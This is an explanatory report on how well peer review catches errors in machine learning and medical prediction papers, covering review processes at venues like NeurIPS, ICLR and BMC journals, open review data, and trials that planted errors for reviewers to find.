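# What peer review catches and misses in safety-critical machine learning papers

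## How machine learning papers are reviewed, and which reviews can be read

In peer review, researchers who had no part in a study read it and advise on whether to publish it. In machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data, most papers go to large annual conferences, while papers on medical uses often go to journals. Some of these papers bear on people's safety, such as those reporting that a model finds pneumonia on chest X-rays, plans a safe path for a car or predicts that two aircraft will come too close. A hospital or a regulator may later run its own checks, but until a paper appears, its reviewers are often the only outsiders who have examined the evidence.

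The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three main general machine learning conferences, received 490 submissions in 2017, according to *Paper Copilot* (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025). For its 2026 conference, it received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, and accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% (ICLR, 2026).

### From submission to final version

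A team that has trained a model to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays might send its paper to NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. Under the NeurIPS handbook for 2026, the authors upload an anonymous PDF with at most nine pages of main text, an appendix of any length, and a checklist covering topics such as reproducibility and research ethics. They may add a file of code and data. The organisers can reject a paper that breaks the rules on length or anonymity without sending it to reviewers, which researchers call desk rejection. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organisers assign the papers.

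Each reviewer then writes a report with a summary, the paper's strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, and scores, including an overall score from 1 to 6. An ICLR paper typically gets three to five reports, and about two-thirds of papers got exactly four in 2024 and 2025, according to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025).

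An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reports. At NeurIPS in 2026, the area chair also tells the authors which points matter most for the decision. The authors answer each report in a written rebuttal of up to 10,000 characters. They may describe new results but cannot upload a new version of the paper. The reviewers and area chair discuss the paper, first with the authors and then among themselves, and the area chair settles on a recommendation with a senior colleague. If the paper is accepted, the authors prepare the final, or camera-ready, version, with a tenth page to make room for changes. NeurIPS expects them to revise in response to the reviews, but the reviewers do not normally read the paper again. Whether the authors keep a commitment, meaning a promise in the rebuttal to add, change or release something, is therefore largely up to them.

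Other conferences change the middle steps of this process. ICLR lets authors upload revised papers during the discussion and uses software to mark the differences, though reviewers may ignore changes that depart too far from the original. MICCAI, a large medical imaging conference, sorts papers before any rebuttal. MICCAI (2024) provisionally accepted about 11% of the papers it reviewed, rejected 35% early and invited 54% to respond. The Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), which also takes papers on driving, introduced something similar in 2026. Under its *Instruction for Reviewers*, a paper that no reviewer scores "weak accept" or better becomes a candidate for rejection without rebuttal. This saves effort on papers unlikely to be accepted, but if the reviewers have misread one of them, its authors get no chance to point that out.

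At a journal, an editor runs the process, with no common deadline. The editor decides whether to send the paper for review and picks the reviewers, who for the X-ray paper might be a radiologist, a statistician and someone who builds such models. The editor then rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for a revision. If asked to revise, the authors return a changed manuscript with a point-by-point reply, and the editor commonly sends both back to the same reviewers. Several rounds can follow, over many months. This can help reviewers catch errors, because a journal reviewer who asked for a new analysis usually sees it in the paper, while a NeurIPS reviewer sees a description of it in a rebuttal.

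A flawed paper can still be published after it is rejected. Timothy Behrens, editor-in-chief of the biology journal eLife, told Bradford, in *Transparent Peer Review*, that little stops persistent authors from sending an unrevised manuscript to one journal after another until reviewers overlook the flaw. Authors can do the same with conferences. ICLR's rules expressly allow them to submit a rejected paper elsewhere, modified or not. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, since these could reveal who wrote it, so new reviewers may have to find the same flaws again.

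### What a reviewer has to work with

Reviewers work to short deadlines, mostly unpaid and on top of their jobs. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave reviewers four weeks in 2026, and for 2025 it aimed for around five papers per reviewer. In 2025, MICCAI gave reviewers less than three weeks, from 28 March to 16 April, and had about 2,585 reviewers for 3,669 submissions.

A submission may or may not include code. NeurIPS encourages authors to upload it but does not require reviewers to open it or read any other supplementary material. It warns reviewers who run the code to isolate it from the rest of their computer because nobody has vetted it. ICLR also makes reading the appendix optional for reviewers, although authors often put the details of how they split their data there.

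Reviewers have even less access to the data. NeurIPS limits the file that authors can attach to 100 megabytes, and a single chest CT scan of 300 slices, at 512 by 512 pixels and two bytes per pixel, takes up about 157 megabytes before compression. Authors who submit a new dataset can link to it instead, but hospitals seldom allow patient scans to be shared this way. In practice a reviewer judges the X-ray paper from its text, tables and figures.

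Then there is knowledge of the field in which people will use the model. ICML asked in 2025 for research experience equal to that of a second-year graduate student in machine learning or a related field, and for two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. It asked for no knowledge of medicine or transport. A reviewer can meet that standard, understand the neural network thoroughly, and have no idea that hospitals tend to X-ray their sickest patients in bed with portable machines. (This turns out to matter, as the last of the definitions below shows.)

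NeurIPS asks reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A reviewer who picks 3, "fairly confident", also declares that "Math/other details were not carefully checked." It would be normal for a paper to receive three favourable reviews at that level, possibly without any of the reviewers having verified a calculation.

Venues differ on whether reviewers may use AI. ICML forbade it in 2025. CoRL allows it in 2026 once reviewers have read the paper and formed their own view. NeurIPS planned an experiment for 2026 in which each reviewer could use an approved language model on some papers but not on others.

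### Leakage, external validation, reproduction and risk of bias

Much of the argument over whether a paper's result holds up turns on four terms, and the X-ray model can illustrate all of them.

Data leakage occurs when a model is trained or tested using information it would not have in real use, which inflates its measured performance. For example, a team might shuffle all its chest X-rays and set aside a fifth for testing. Patients with several X-rays will then appear in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by recognising a patient's ribs or pacemaker without having learned much about pneumonia.

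External validation means testing a model on data from a place, time or population other than the one it was built on. If the team trained its model on X-rays from a hospital in Lyon, a test on X-rays from a hospital in Osaka would be external validation. Testing on the fifth of the Lyon X-rays that the team set aside would not count, even if no patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

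Reproducing a paper's result means obtaining it again, either from the paper's own code and data or from its description. For example, another group might download a team's code and X-rays, run the code, and get the same 94% accuracy. That rules out a typing error or an invented number, but not leakage. If the code puts X-rays from the same patient in both the training and test sets, rerunning it repeats the mistake and gives the same 94%.

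Risk of bias is a structured judgement of how likely a study's design is to have distorted its result. Suppose the pneumonia X-rays came from portable bedside machines and the healthy ones from an outpatient clinic. An assessor would rate the risk as high because the model could have learned to tell the machines apart, and would not have to prove that it did.

### Which reviews anyone can read

Most of what outsiders know about reviewing in machine learning comes from one conference, ICLR. It publishes the reports on every submission, whether accepted, rejected or withdrawn, on the website OpenReview, and adds the authors' names after the decisions. This is the field's fullest open review record, meaning review reports and author responses that anyone can read. Kargaran and colleagues point out that studies based on it avoid survivorship bias, the distortion caused by looking only at cases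 that passed a selection process.

The record is still incomplete because OpenReview displays only the final scores. When a reviewer raises a score after the rebuttal, the new score replaces the old one. Yang and colleagues take regular snapshots to preserve the earlier scores. Without archives like theirs, outsiders could not study how rebuttals change scores.

The scores from ICLR 2026 are of little use for studying what rebuttals achieved. On 27 November 2025 ICLR learned that a dataset with details of 10,000 submissions was circulating. Someone had exploited a weakness in OpenReview to collect the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. After reports of threats and attempted collusion, the organisers reset every score to its value before the rebuttal and assigned new area chairs. Language models probably also wrote some of the reviews, since ICLR ran two detectors over all of them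 and alerted area chairs to those that both marked as entirely machine-written.

Researchers can reintroduce selection when they clean the data. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) covers 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 but excludes withdrawn and incomplete cases. It includes 8,629 papers for 2025, compared with 11,672 in the corpus of Kargaran and colleagues. The missing quarter must include many papers that were withdrawn after harsh reviews, which are the papers needed to study the errors that reviewers catch.

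Other conferences mainly publish reviews of accepted papers. NeurIPS publishes reviews of rejected papers only if their authors opt in, and ICML adopted the same policy in 2025. Authors who opt in after a rejection may well be those who think the reviewers were wrong, so their cases are unlikely to be typical. Under its *Reviewer Guidelines*, MICCAI publishes reviews only for accepted papers, along with the author responses and the area chairs' assessments. Its open reviews are online from 2021 onwards.

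The journal Nature Communications introduced optional publication of reviewers' reports in 2016 and made it compulsory in 2022, as Bradford recounts. Nature (2025) made it automatic for published research papers submitted from 16 June 2025. Journals from the biomedical publisher BMC also publish reports alongside articles, and Richardson's *Datasets* offers the complete archives of 14 of these journals, including BMC Medicine and BMC Cancer. None of the journals mentioned here releases reports on papers it rejects.

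Few reviews of autonomous driving papers are public. CoRL publishes reviews and rebuttals of accepted papers but keeps rejected papers private. Paper Copilot's *CORL 2025 Venue Overview* lists 263 papers, all accepted, and only six have the keyword "autonomous driving". Many papers on how cars perceive their surroundings go to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, which states that its reviews and author responses "will never be made public". Outsiders can see only what volunteers share. Yang and colleagues asked 357 CVPR authors in 2025 whether they would release their anonymised scores, and 191 agreed. ICLR also takes papers on robotics and autonomy, so its record is the most likely place to find reviews of a rejected driving paper.

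Coverage of aviation is worse, because the research corpora described here include no aviation conference or journal. They contain an aviation paper only if its authors submitted it to a general venue.

*A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, by Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), is one of two collections that made the wider study of reviews possible. It contains about 14,700 papers from several conferences and a public preprint server, but only about 3,000 of them come with reviews. Of those reviews, 85% are of papers that NeurIPS (then called NIPS) had accepted. The collection includes reviews of only 315 rejected papers.

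Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2022) took more care over consent and licences in *NLPeer*, but this limited which reviews they could include. Part of the dataset comes from ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system for language technology papers. There, the reviewer, the program chairs and the paper's authors all had to agree to each donation, and the chairs allowed donations only for accepted papers (Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2023, *Donation-based Peer Review Data Collection at ARR*). Scores in the donated parts skew positive. Most of NLPeer, however, comes from F1000Research, a platform that posts papers first and reviews them openly afterwards. That part includes papers that reviewers refused to approve, many of them on medicine and public health.

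| Corpus | Papers | Reviews | Whose reviews it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeerRead (Kang and colleagues) | 14,784 | 10,770 | About 3,000 of the papers, most of them accepted |
| NLPeer (Dycke and colleagues) | 5,672 | 11,515 | 4,949 papers from F1000Research, the rest from language technology venues |
| ICLR 2024 and 2025 (Kargaran and colleagues) | 19,077 | 74,776 | Accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers |
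| BMC archives (Richardson) | 14 journals | No published count | Published articles only |

Reviews of accepted papers alone can badly understate how many errors reviewers catch. In a hypothetical case, 100 submissions contain data leakage, and reviewers notice it in 70. The venue rejects 60 of those and accepts the other 10 after the authors fix the problem. It also accepts the 30 papers in which nobody noticed the leakage. Someone who reads the reports on the 40 accepted papers will find leakage mentioned in 10 of them and conclude that reviewers catch a quarter of such errors, when they caught 70%.

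### Four ways to measure what review catches

The obvious way to study reviews is to read them and classify their contents. *Peer review analyze* (Ghosal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) did this for about 17,000 sentences from 1,199 ICLR 2018 reviews, labelling each sentence by the part of the paper it addressed, the quality it judged (such as novelty or soundness), its purpose and its importance. Such work gives a good picture of what reviewers discuss, but it cannot measure the share of errors they find, because nobody knows how many errors the papers contained and some of the criticisms will be mistaken.

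When a report doesn't mention some quality of a paper, readers also can't easily tell whether the reviewer considered it. Kang and colleagues studied nine reports whose writers had also scored the paper on qualities such as clarity and originality, and tried to infer those scores from the text. They could infer about half of them. For the rest, the reviewers had formed a view but left it out of the text.

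Publishing reviews may also change what reviewers are willing to write. Behrens told Bradford that signed reviews at eLife are almost always more positive than unsigned ones. But Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor-in-chief, saw no noticeable change in quality when her journals began to publish reports. Reviewers at those journals stay anonymous unless they choose otherwise.

Experimenters can insert flaws into a paper on purpose before giving it to reviewers. Because they know how many flaws they planted, they can calculate a detection rate, the share of those flaws that a reviewer reports. Planting a wrong sample size or a conclusion that goes beyond the data takes a few altered lines, but a leak in the code that prepares the X-rays is difficult to plant in a manuscript at all. The test may therefore favour the kinds of flaw that reviewers can see on the page. Reviewers who suspect a test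 may also read more closely than they would read the fifth paper in a real batch, or less closely if they know that no real decision depends on them.

Comparing versions of a paper comes closer to measuring what readers care about, which is whether the error is gone. Researchers compare the submitted paper with the camera-ready or published version to find corrections, and NLPeer supplies both versions for this purpose. The cause of a correction is hard to establish, because authors keep working while they wait for reviews, and a co-author may find the mistake before any reviewer does. Kargaran and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether an improvement in a revised ICLR paper came from the rebuttal, the review or something else. The method also requires a later version, so it misses cases where reviewers find a fatal flaw and the authors abandon the paper, even though review has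 worked as well as it can in those cases.

In an audit, specialists take published papers, rate their risk of bias or rerun their code, and report the flaws they find. Audits are the most direct evidence of what gets past reviewers, and medicine has many of them. But they cover only published papers, so they cannot show how many bad papers review stopped, and auditors tend to pick topics where they expect trouble. Auditors may also apply a stricter standard than the journal had at the time, sometimes one that did not yet exist. A flaw in a published paper also doesn't prove that the reviewers missed it, because they may have raised it and the editor may have accepted the paper anyway. An auditor can check this for an article in BMC Medicine by reading the reviewers' reports, but only the authors and the program committee can do so for a driving paper at CVPR.

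## What reviewers write about medical prediction papers

A clinical prediction model takes information about a patient, such as age, blood results or a scan, and estimates the chance that the patient has a disease or will develop one. If doctors use it to choose who gets a biopsy or more chemotherapy, mistakes in building or testing it can harm patients. BMC's open peer review reports show what reviewers wrote about papers on such models before publication.

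### Cancer models in BMC journals

In *Peer review of prediction model studies in oncology needs improvement*, Ma, MacCarthy and colleagues (2025) assessed peer review reports on cancer prediction models that BMC journals published in 2021. They included only models built with regression, statistical methods that weight each patient characteristic and add up the results. Two investigators evaluated each report independently, and a third researcher helped resolve disagreements. They used ARCADIA, a 13-item checklist for judging the quality of review reports, and added criteria such as word count and which parts of the paper the reviewer commented on.

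The median report was 243 words long. The longest had 677 words and the shortest had none, presumably because a reviewer sent in a recommendation without comments.

| What the reviewer did | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Commented mainly on methods or results | 82.7% |
| Commented on presentation | 67.3% |
| Evaluated the statistical methods | 38.5% |
| Suggested statistical revisions | 19.2% |
| Addressed the study's limitations | Under 20% |
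| Addressed departures from the protocol, or data availability | Under 1% |
| Verified adherence to a reporting guideline | None |

The smallest sample that produces all four exact percentages is 52 reports, with counts of 43, 35, 20 and 10. If the sample was 52, sampling error is large, and the true share of reviewers who evaluate the statistics could be anywhere from about a quarter to about a half.

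Most of these reviewers commented on methods or results, but fewer than half evaluated the statistics. A reviewer can discuss methods at length without evaluating the statistics, for example by asking which hospitals took part and when they recruited patients. Only half as many reviewers suggested a statistical change. The others who evaluated the statistics may have found nothing wrong, or may have pointed out a problem without suggesting a fix.

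Lack of expertise is a less convincing explanation for the result on reporting guidelines. TRIPOD lists what a clinical prediction model paper should report, including how the team handled missing values, and a patient reader can check a manuscript against it without much statistical training. One reviewer mentioned the use of a guideline, and none checked whether the authors had followed it. Authors also seem to pay TRIPOD little attention. *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* reports that only six of 140 studies from three radiology journals cited it. One of the journals advised authors to consult TRIPOD without requiring it, and the other two did not mention it. Reviewers are unlikely to check whether a paper follows a guideline unless they are asked to.

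Counting topics can also make a report look better than it is. *The world's laziest peer reviewer* (Richardson, 2025) reprints a BMC Cancer report on a model that predicts bladder cancer survival from the activity of three genes. The model had an AUROC of about 0.65, meaning that it ranked a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The report is about 300 words long, which is longer than the median in the cancer study. The reviewer called the topic timely, suggested five more papers to cite, and asked the authors to improve the English and imagine the field in five years' time, but had "nothing to add" on the methods and statistics.

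Richardson searched for the report's stock phrases and found dozens of nearly identical reports on other papers. Someone counting topics would still have to record that this reviewer addressed presentation, and arguably methods too, since the reviewer wrote that the methods "sound good". Reports from this template are rare. Richardson found them on 45 of roughly 37,800 articles in six BMC journals, though the real number may be higher.

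The study by Ma and colleagues has several limits. The papers it examined date from 2021, three years before the release of TRIPOD+AI, the version of the guideline that covers machine learning. It leaves out neural networks and other methods that raise their own questions, such as how the team chose among thousands of possible settings. Because it relies on BMC's reports, it covers only published papers. Some journals also have statistical editors, whose checks may not appear in reviewers' reports.

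BMC's open peer review probably doesn't explain the thin reports. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* compared BMC Infectious Diseases, which used open review, with BMC Microbiology, which kept reviewers anonymous. The open reports scored about 5% higher for quality, including on methodology. But the two journals cover different subjects, and a randomised trial at the BMJ found no significant difference between named and anonymous reviewers.

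Results from one field may not carry over to another, even among BMC journals. *Pride and prejudice* sampled reports on papers of all kinds from ten of these journals. Reviewers asked for additional analysis in 17 of 64 reports at BMC Cancer, 33 of 60 at Environmental Health, and 3 of 60 at the infectious diseases journal.

Ma and colleagues conclude that weak reviewing could allow biased models to harm patients. That is plausible, but they can't show it from their data, which cover only the reviewers' reports, not the errors in the papers.

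### Problems that reviewers raised at JMIR AI

Reviewers at another journal did raise methodological faults, and the record of their comments includes rejected papers. JMIR AI, a journal on AI in medicine, opened at the beginning of 2022. El Emam, Klement and Malin (2023), in *Reporting and Methodological Observations on Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Studies*, went through the reviewers' comments on papers submitted during its first year, whatever the journal had decided about them. They kept to papers that used machine learning to diagnose patients or predict what would happen to them, and counted the criticisms to find the most common. These were the recurring problems:

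- Some teams risked data leakage by placing several records from the same patient in both the training and test sets. The editorial asks authors to state whether their data contain repeated or correlated observations, and what they did about them.
- Some studies began with many patients and used only a fraction. If 1,000 patients qualify and the model uses 500, readers need to know how the 500 differ from the rest. Doctors may have ordered fewer tests for milder cases, for example, in which case dropping incomplete records leaves a sicker group.
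- Authors did not always report how many values were missing for each variable, or whether they had dropped incomplete records or filled the gaps with estimates.
- Authors chose a complicated model without giving a reason. The editorial recommends comparing it with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. It cites a systematic review in which logistic regression performed about as well as machine learning on clinical predictions.
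- Authors left out how they had tuned the model, meaning how they had picked settings such as its size or learning speed.
- Authors turned a probability into a yes or no without justifying the cut-off.

Poor tuning can produce a misleading score even when no patient appears in both the training and test sets. Suppose a team tries 50 settings, scores each on the same test patients and reports the best. Some of that score is luck, because the winning setting happened to suit those patients. El Emam and colleagues suggest nested cross-validation, which uses one set of patients to choose the settings and another to score the result, then repeats the procedure with the patients divided differently.

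The cut-off can do as much damage. Many programs use 0.5 by default, so they flag a patient only if the model puts the risk at 50% or more. Suppose a complication affects 5% of patients, and the model never estimates a patient's risk above 30%. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flags no one and misses every case, but still classifies 95% of patients correctly.

El Emam and colleagues also write that when a reviewer found a weakness, authors tended to add it to the "Limitations" section and leave the study unchanged. They accept this when the constraint is outside the authors' control. For instance, a test on a donor's lung before transplantation can't include the recipient's immune response, because surgeons can't take tissue right after the operation. But a team that has split its data badly can split them again, and if it only discloses the leak, the reported result is still inflated.

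The editorial is good evidence that some reviewers notice leakage, bad tuning and selective samples. We can't tell from it how often they do, because El Emam and colleagues published no counts and had to use their own judgement where comments overlapped or only hinted at a problem. A fault could be among the most common criticisms even if most reviewers of papers with that fault didn't mention it. The difference from BMC may also arise because a journal devoted to AI probably recruits more reviewers who build models.

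### An objection about test data, followed into print

Published review files allow a closer look at a single criticism. Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2024) compared foundation models for pathology in *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology*, which Nature Biomedical Engineering published in 2025. These are large models trained on huge numbers of microscope images so that others can adapt them to particular tasks. The researchers used each foundation model to convert tissue slides into lists of numbers, then trained a smaller model on those numbers to predict, for example, whether a tumour carried a mutation that affects treatment. They trained the smaller models on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, and tested them on slides from other sources. Across 31 tasks, a foundation model called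 CONCH came first.

The first reviewer, whose report is in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, doubted that the test was as independent as the team claimed. About half the tasks used slides from CPTAC, a second public collection, which the reviewer said had "obvious overlap with TCGA". If the same patients were in both, the smaller models had already been trained on some of the test cases. The reviewer also suspected a less direct leak in CONCH, which was trained on pictures and captions from published articles. Pathologists often publish pictures of TCGA slides, so CONCH's training data might have included some of the same material.

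Neidlinger and colleagues replied that there was no overlap, and they state in the revised manuscript that the parts of CPTAC they used, CPTAC-2 and CPTAC-3, share no patients with TCGA. They add that none of the foundation models had been trained on CPTAC or on their slides from hospitals in several countries. The reviewer accepted this, writing that the response had dealt with "all my major concerns", and praised the efforts to prevent contamination between training and test data.

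The most serious-sounding objection in the file was probably mistaken, at least about patients. It was still worth raising, because leakage of this kind would have undermined about half the tests, and the revised paper now includes a specific statement that readers can check against the patient identifiers. Less direct leakage through CONCH's training data is harder to rule out, because CONCH learned from more than a million captioned images. Someone who only classified the reviewers' comments would have counted this objection as a successful catch of data leakage.

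Other comments changed the results more. The second reviewer asked the team to add newer models, including Virchow2, and the comparison grew to 19 models. Virchow2 almost tied with CONCH, with an average AUROC of 0.709 against 0.711. A hospital laboratory reading the first version would have seen CONCH as the clear leader, with UNI and H-optimus named as next best. The additions also tested the first reviewer's view that CONCH had won simply because it learned from text as well as images. Two other models trained that way, BiomedCLIP and PLIP, averaged only 0.66 and 0.64.

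The second reviewer also worried about the pen marks that pathologists sometimes make on slides. The team's own images showed some models focusing on these marks. The team checked 50 random slides from each test source and found pen marks on 90% of those from one German study, 22% of those from Bern, and none from elsewhere. They reported that the marks were spread equally across the categories the models had to distinguish, so the ink should not have inflated the scores. This is a reasonable answer for these slides, but it doesn't rule out the problem at a hospital where doctors mark only suspicious slides.

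One change in Neidlinger et al. (2025) closely follows a reviewer's request. In the second round, the first reviewer noticed that CONCH did not stand out when the team trained on few patients or predicted rare conditions, and complained that readers would still think it "aced in all conditions". The revised abstract had not mentioned this. In the published abstract, the team describes CONCH's lead as less pronounced in those two situations. The reviewer could make the request only because the journal had sent the revised manuscript back for another review.

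The published abstract also dropped "truly" from the manuscript's reference to a lack of independent tests on "truly external cohorts". The team may have removed the word because of the overlap dispute, or an editor may just have been shortening the text.

The first reviewer's opening report is more than 800 words long, over three times the BMC median. The reviewer knew where the public slide collections came from and what CONCH had been trained on. Without that knowledge, the reviewer would have had little reason to question the word "external".

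### Whether prestigious journals review methods more closely

Readers can rarely check whether reports like that one appear mainly at selective journals, because most leading medical journals keep their reviewers' reports private. *Prevalence of Short Peer Reviews in 3 Leading General Medical Journals* looked at the 20 general medical journals with the highest impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Only the BMJ, BMC Medicine and PLOS Medicine had published reviewers' reports for any of their research articles.

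Severin, Strinzel and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between journal impact factor and the thoroughness and helpfulness of peer reviews*, avoided this problem by using Publons, a website where researchers record their reviews to get credit for them. They sampled 10,000 reports written for 1,644 medical and life science journals, taking 1,000 from each of ten groups of journals ranked by impact factor. Two coders labelled 2,000 sentences by topic by hand. The team used such labels to train a language model, which classified all 188,106 sentences in the reports.

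| | Lowest impact factors | Highest impact factors |
|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 185 | 387 |
| Average number of sentences on methods | 5.8 | 12.3 |
| Share of sentences on methods | 40.4% | 51.8% |
| Share of sentences on presentation | 32.9% | 25.0% |
| Share of sentences with suggestions or solutions | 36.9% | 30.3% |

Reviewers for the most cited journals wrote about twice as many sentences on methods as those for the least cited. The pattern held when Severin and colleagues left out very short reports and adjusted for the reviewer's discipline, career stage and number of past reviews. The cause is less clear. Reviewers may put less effort into reviews for a journal they think little of, and the better-known journals also had more reviewers from Europe and North America, who tend to write longer reports. The sample may also be skewed, since some reviewers choose which reports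 to upload and may leave out the careless ones.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular paper. The middle half of the reports had between 84 and 359 words in the lowest group and between 213 and 672 in the highest, so a 300-word report would fall within both ranges. Severin and colleagues call the impact factor a bad predictor of how well reviewers will examine an individual manuscript.

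A sentence about methods may also contain very little scrutiny. The words most typical of such sentences were ordinary ones like "data", "patients" and "sample", and a request to state the number of patients counts the same as a sentence that exposes leakage. The cancer study suggests that reviewers write many sentences like that request, since most of its reports dealt with methods or results but fewer than two in five evaluated the statistics.

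## How many errors reviewers find in controlled tests

To measure how many errors reviewers miss, some researchers have sent them papers with planted errors. Most of these tests took place at medical journals and used papers about randomized clinical trials.

### Planted errors in medical papers

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious paper about a migraine treatment, put 10 major and 13 minor errors into it, and sent it to the reviewers of Annals of Emergency Medicine. The 203 who sent back a review missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and 68% of them did not realise that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions.

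Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses with its authors' permission, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. They summarized the results in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*. The median reviewer among the 221 who replied commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference.

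One of the five groups in that trial did not know it was in a study. Its members did about as well as a group that knew and received the same version of the paper. This suggests that reviewers don't read very differently when they suspect a test, but with only about 44 reports per group, the trial could have missed a modest difference.

The BMJ ran a larger test, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published trials about organising clinical work, disguised them, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. They sent the papers to reviewers one at a time, months apart. About 600 reviewers joined, and between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

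*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that all reviewers, on average, found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Reviewers were most likely to notice biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned people to groups. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context.

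These counts may understate what reviewers noticed. A reviewer who has found two good reasons to reject a paper may not bother to list seven more. Among reviewers with no training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, although they reported an average of only 2.13 of its nine major errors. The other 24% did not recommend rejection. A short list may be enough for an editor, but it is less useful to the authors, who can fix two flaws and send the paper to another journal with the other seven still in it.

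The BMJ reviewers who volunteered for the trial may have been better than the journal's typical reviewer. Only 609 of the 1,256 reviewers considered for the trial took part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. Part of the later improvement therefore probably came from weaker reviewers leaving.

### Whether training helped

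Schroter and colleagues ran the trial mainly to test whether training improved reviewing. After reviewers had assessed the first paper, they offered one group a full-day workshop and mailed another a package of exercises to do at home. A control group got neither. The table shows the average number of major errors found, out of nine.

| Test paper | No training | Workshop | Exercises at home |
|---|---|---|---|
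| Second, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, reviewers who trained at home found one more error than the control group, an increase of nearly half. On the third paper, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the first paper and for multiple comparisons.

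Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, reads the evidence slightly more favourably. Its *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports averages of 3.25 errors found with training and 2.7 without, and concludes with low certainty that training may slightly improve detection. Those figures come from one trial with 418 reviewers, almost certainly this one, since they closely match the results for the third paper. Even if the effect is real, trained reviewers still missed nearly two-thirds of the major errors on average.

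Years of education might improve reviewing more than a one-day workshop does, but the evidence conflicts. In another trial summarised by the Peer Review Congress, van Rooyen and colleagues found that reviewers with training in epidemiology or statistics wrote somewhat better reviews, by a quarter of a standard deviation. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers at a specialty journal with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict better ratings. Both studies used people's ratings of reviews and did not count the errors reviewers found.

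### The paper's result and its authors' names

Reviewers may also check a paper less carefully when they like its result. Emerson, Warme and colleagues fabricated a clinical trial in two versions, one in which the treatment worked and one in which it made no difference, and sent them to reviewers at two journals. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, there were more than 200 reviewers and five planted errors, subtle enough to require careful reading. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors (17%) in the no-difference version and 0.41 (8%) in the positive version, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. They also rated the methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53), although the two sections were identical.

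If this bias carries over to machine learning, it would affect most papers in the field, because they usually report that a new method beat older ones. Detection rates also depend heavily on which errors researchers plant. The BMJ figure of about 30% might have been 10% with subtler errors, or 60% with more obvious ones.

An author's fame also seems to influence the verdict. Okike and colleagues gave reviewers at an orthopaedics journal a fabricated paper with five subtle errors, attributed to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Reviewers who could see the names were more likely to recommend accepting it, according to HealthDay's *Reviewers more likely to accept single blind manuscripts* (2016). NeurIPS and ICLR hide authors' names from reviewers, which should reduce this problem unless reviewers recognise the work.

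### The missing test for machine learning

Nobody seems to have published a test like these with human reviewers of machine learning papers. Researchers have planted errors in such papers, but to test software. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested language models, as did the earlier studies it cites that planted errors in papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also covers automated reviewers.

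The figure of about 30% comes from medical reviewers reading about clinical trials, and the rate for machine learning could be higher or lower. Clinical trials follow a familiar design, and reviewers can check them against a well-known list of flaws. The BMJ's test papers were also worse than anything the journal would normally send out for review. Both factors probably made errors easier to find than they would be in a machine learning paper, where a serious mistake may be in code that the reviewer never opens. But reviewers at ICML or NeurIPS often build models like those in the papers they review, and may spot a suspicious result that an outsider would accept.

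### Two committees judging the same papers

Machine learning conferences have run large experiments to measure whether reviewers agree, not how many errors they find. In 2014, the NeurIPS program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a larger version as program chairs in 2021, described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They gave each selected paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people at random between two copies of the paper. The reviewers did not know about the second copy, but the papers' authors did and had to answer each set of reviews separately.

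| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share of split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

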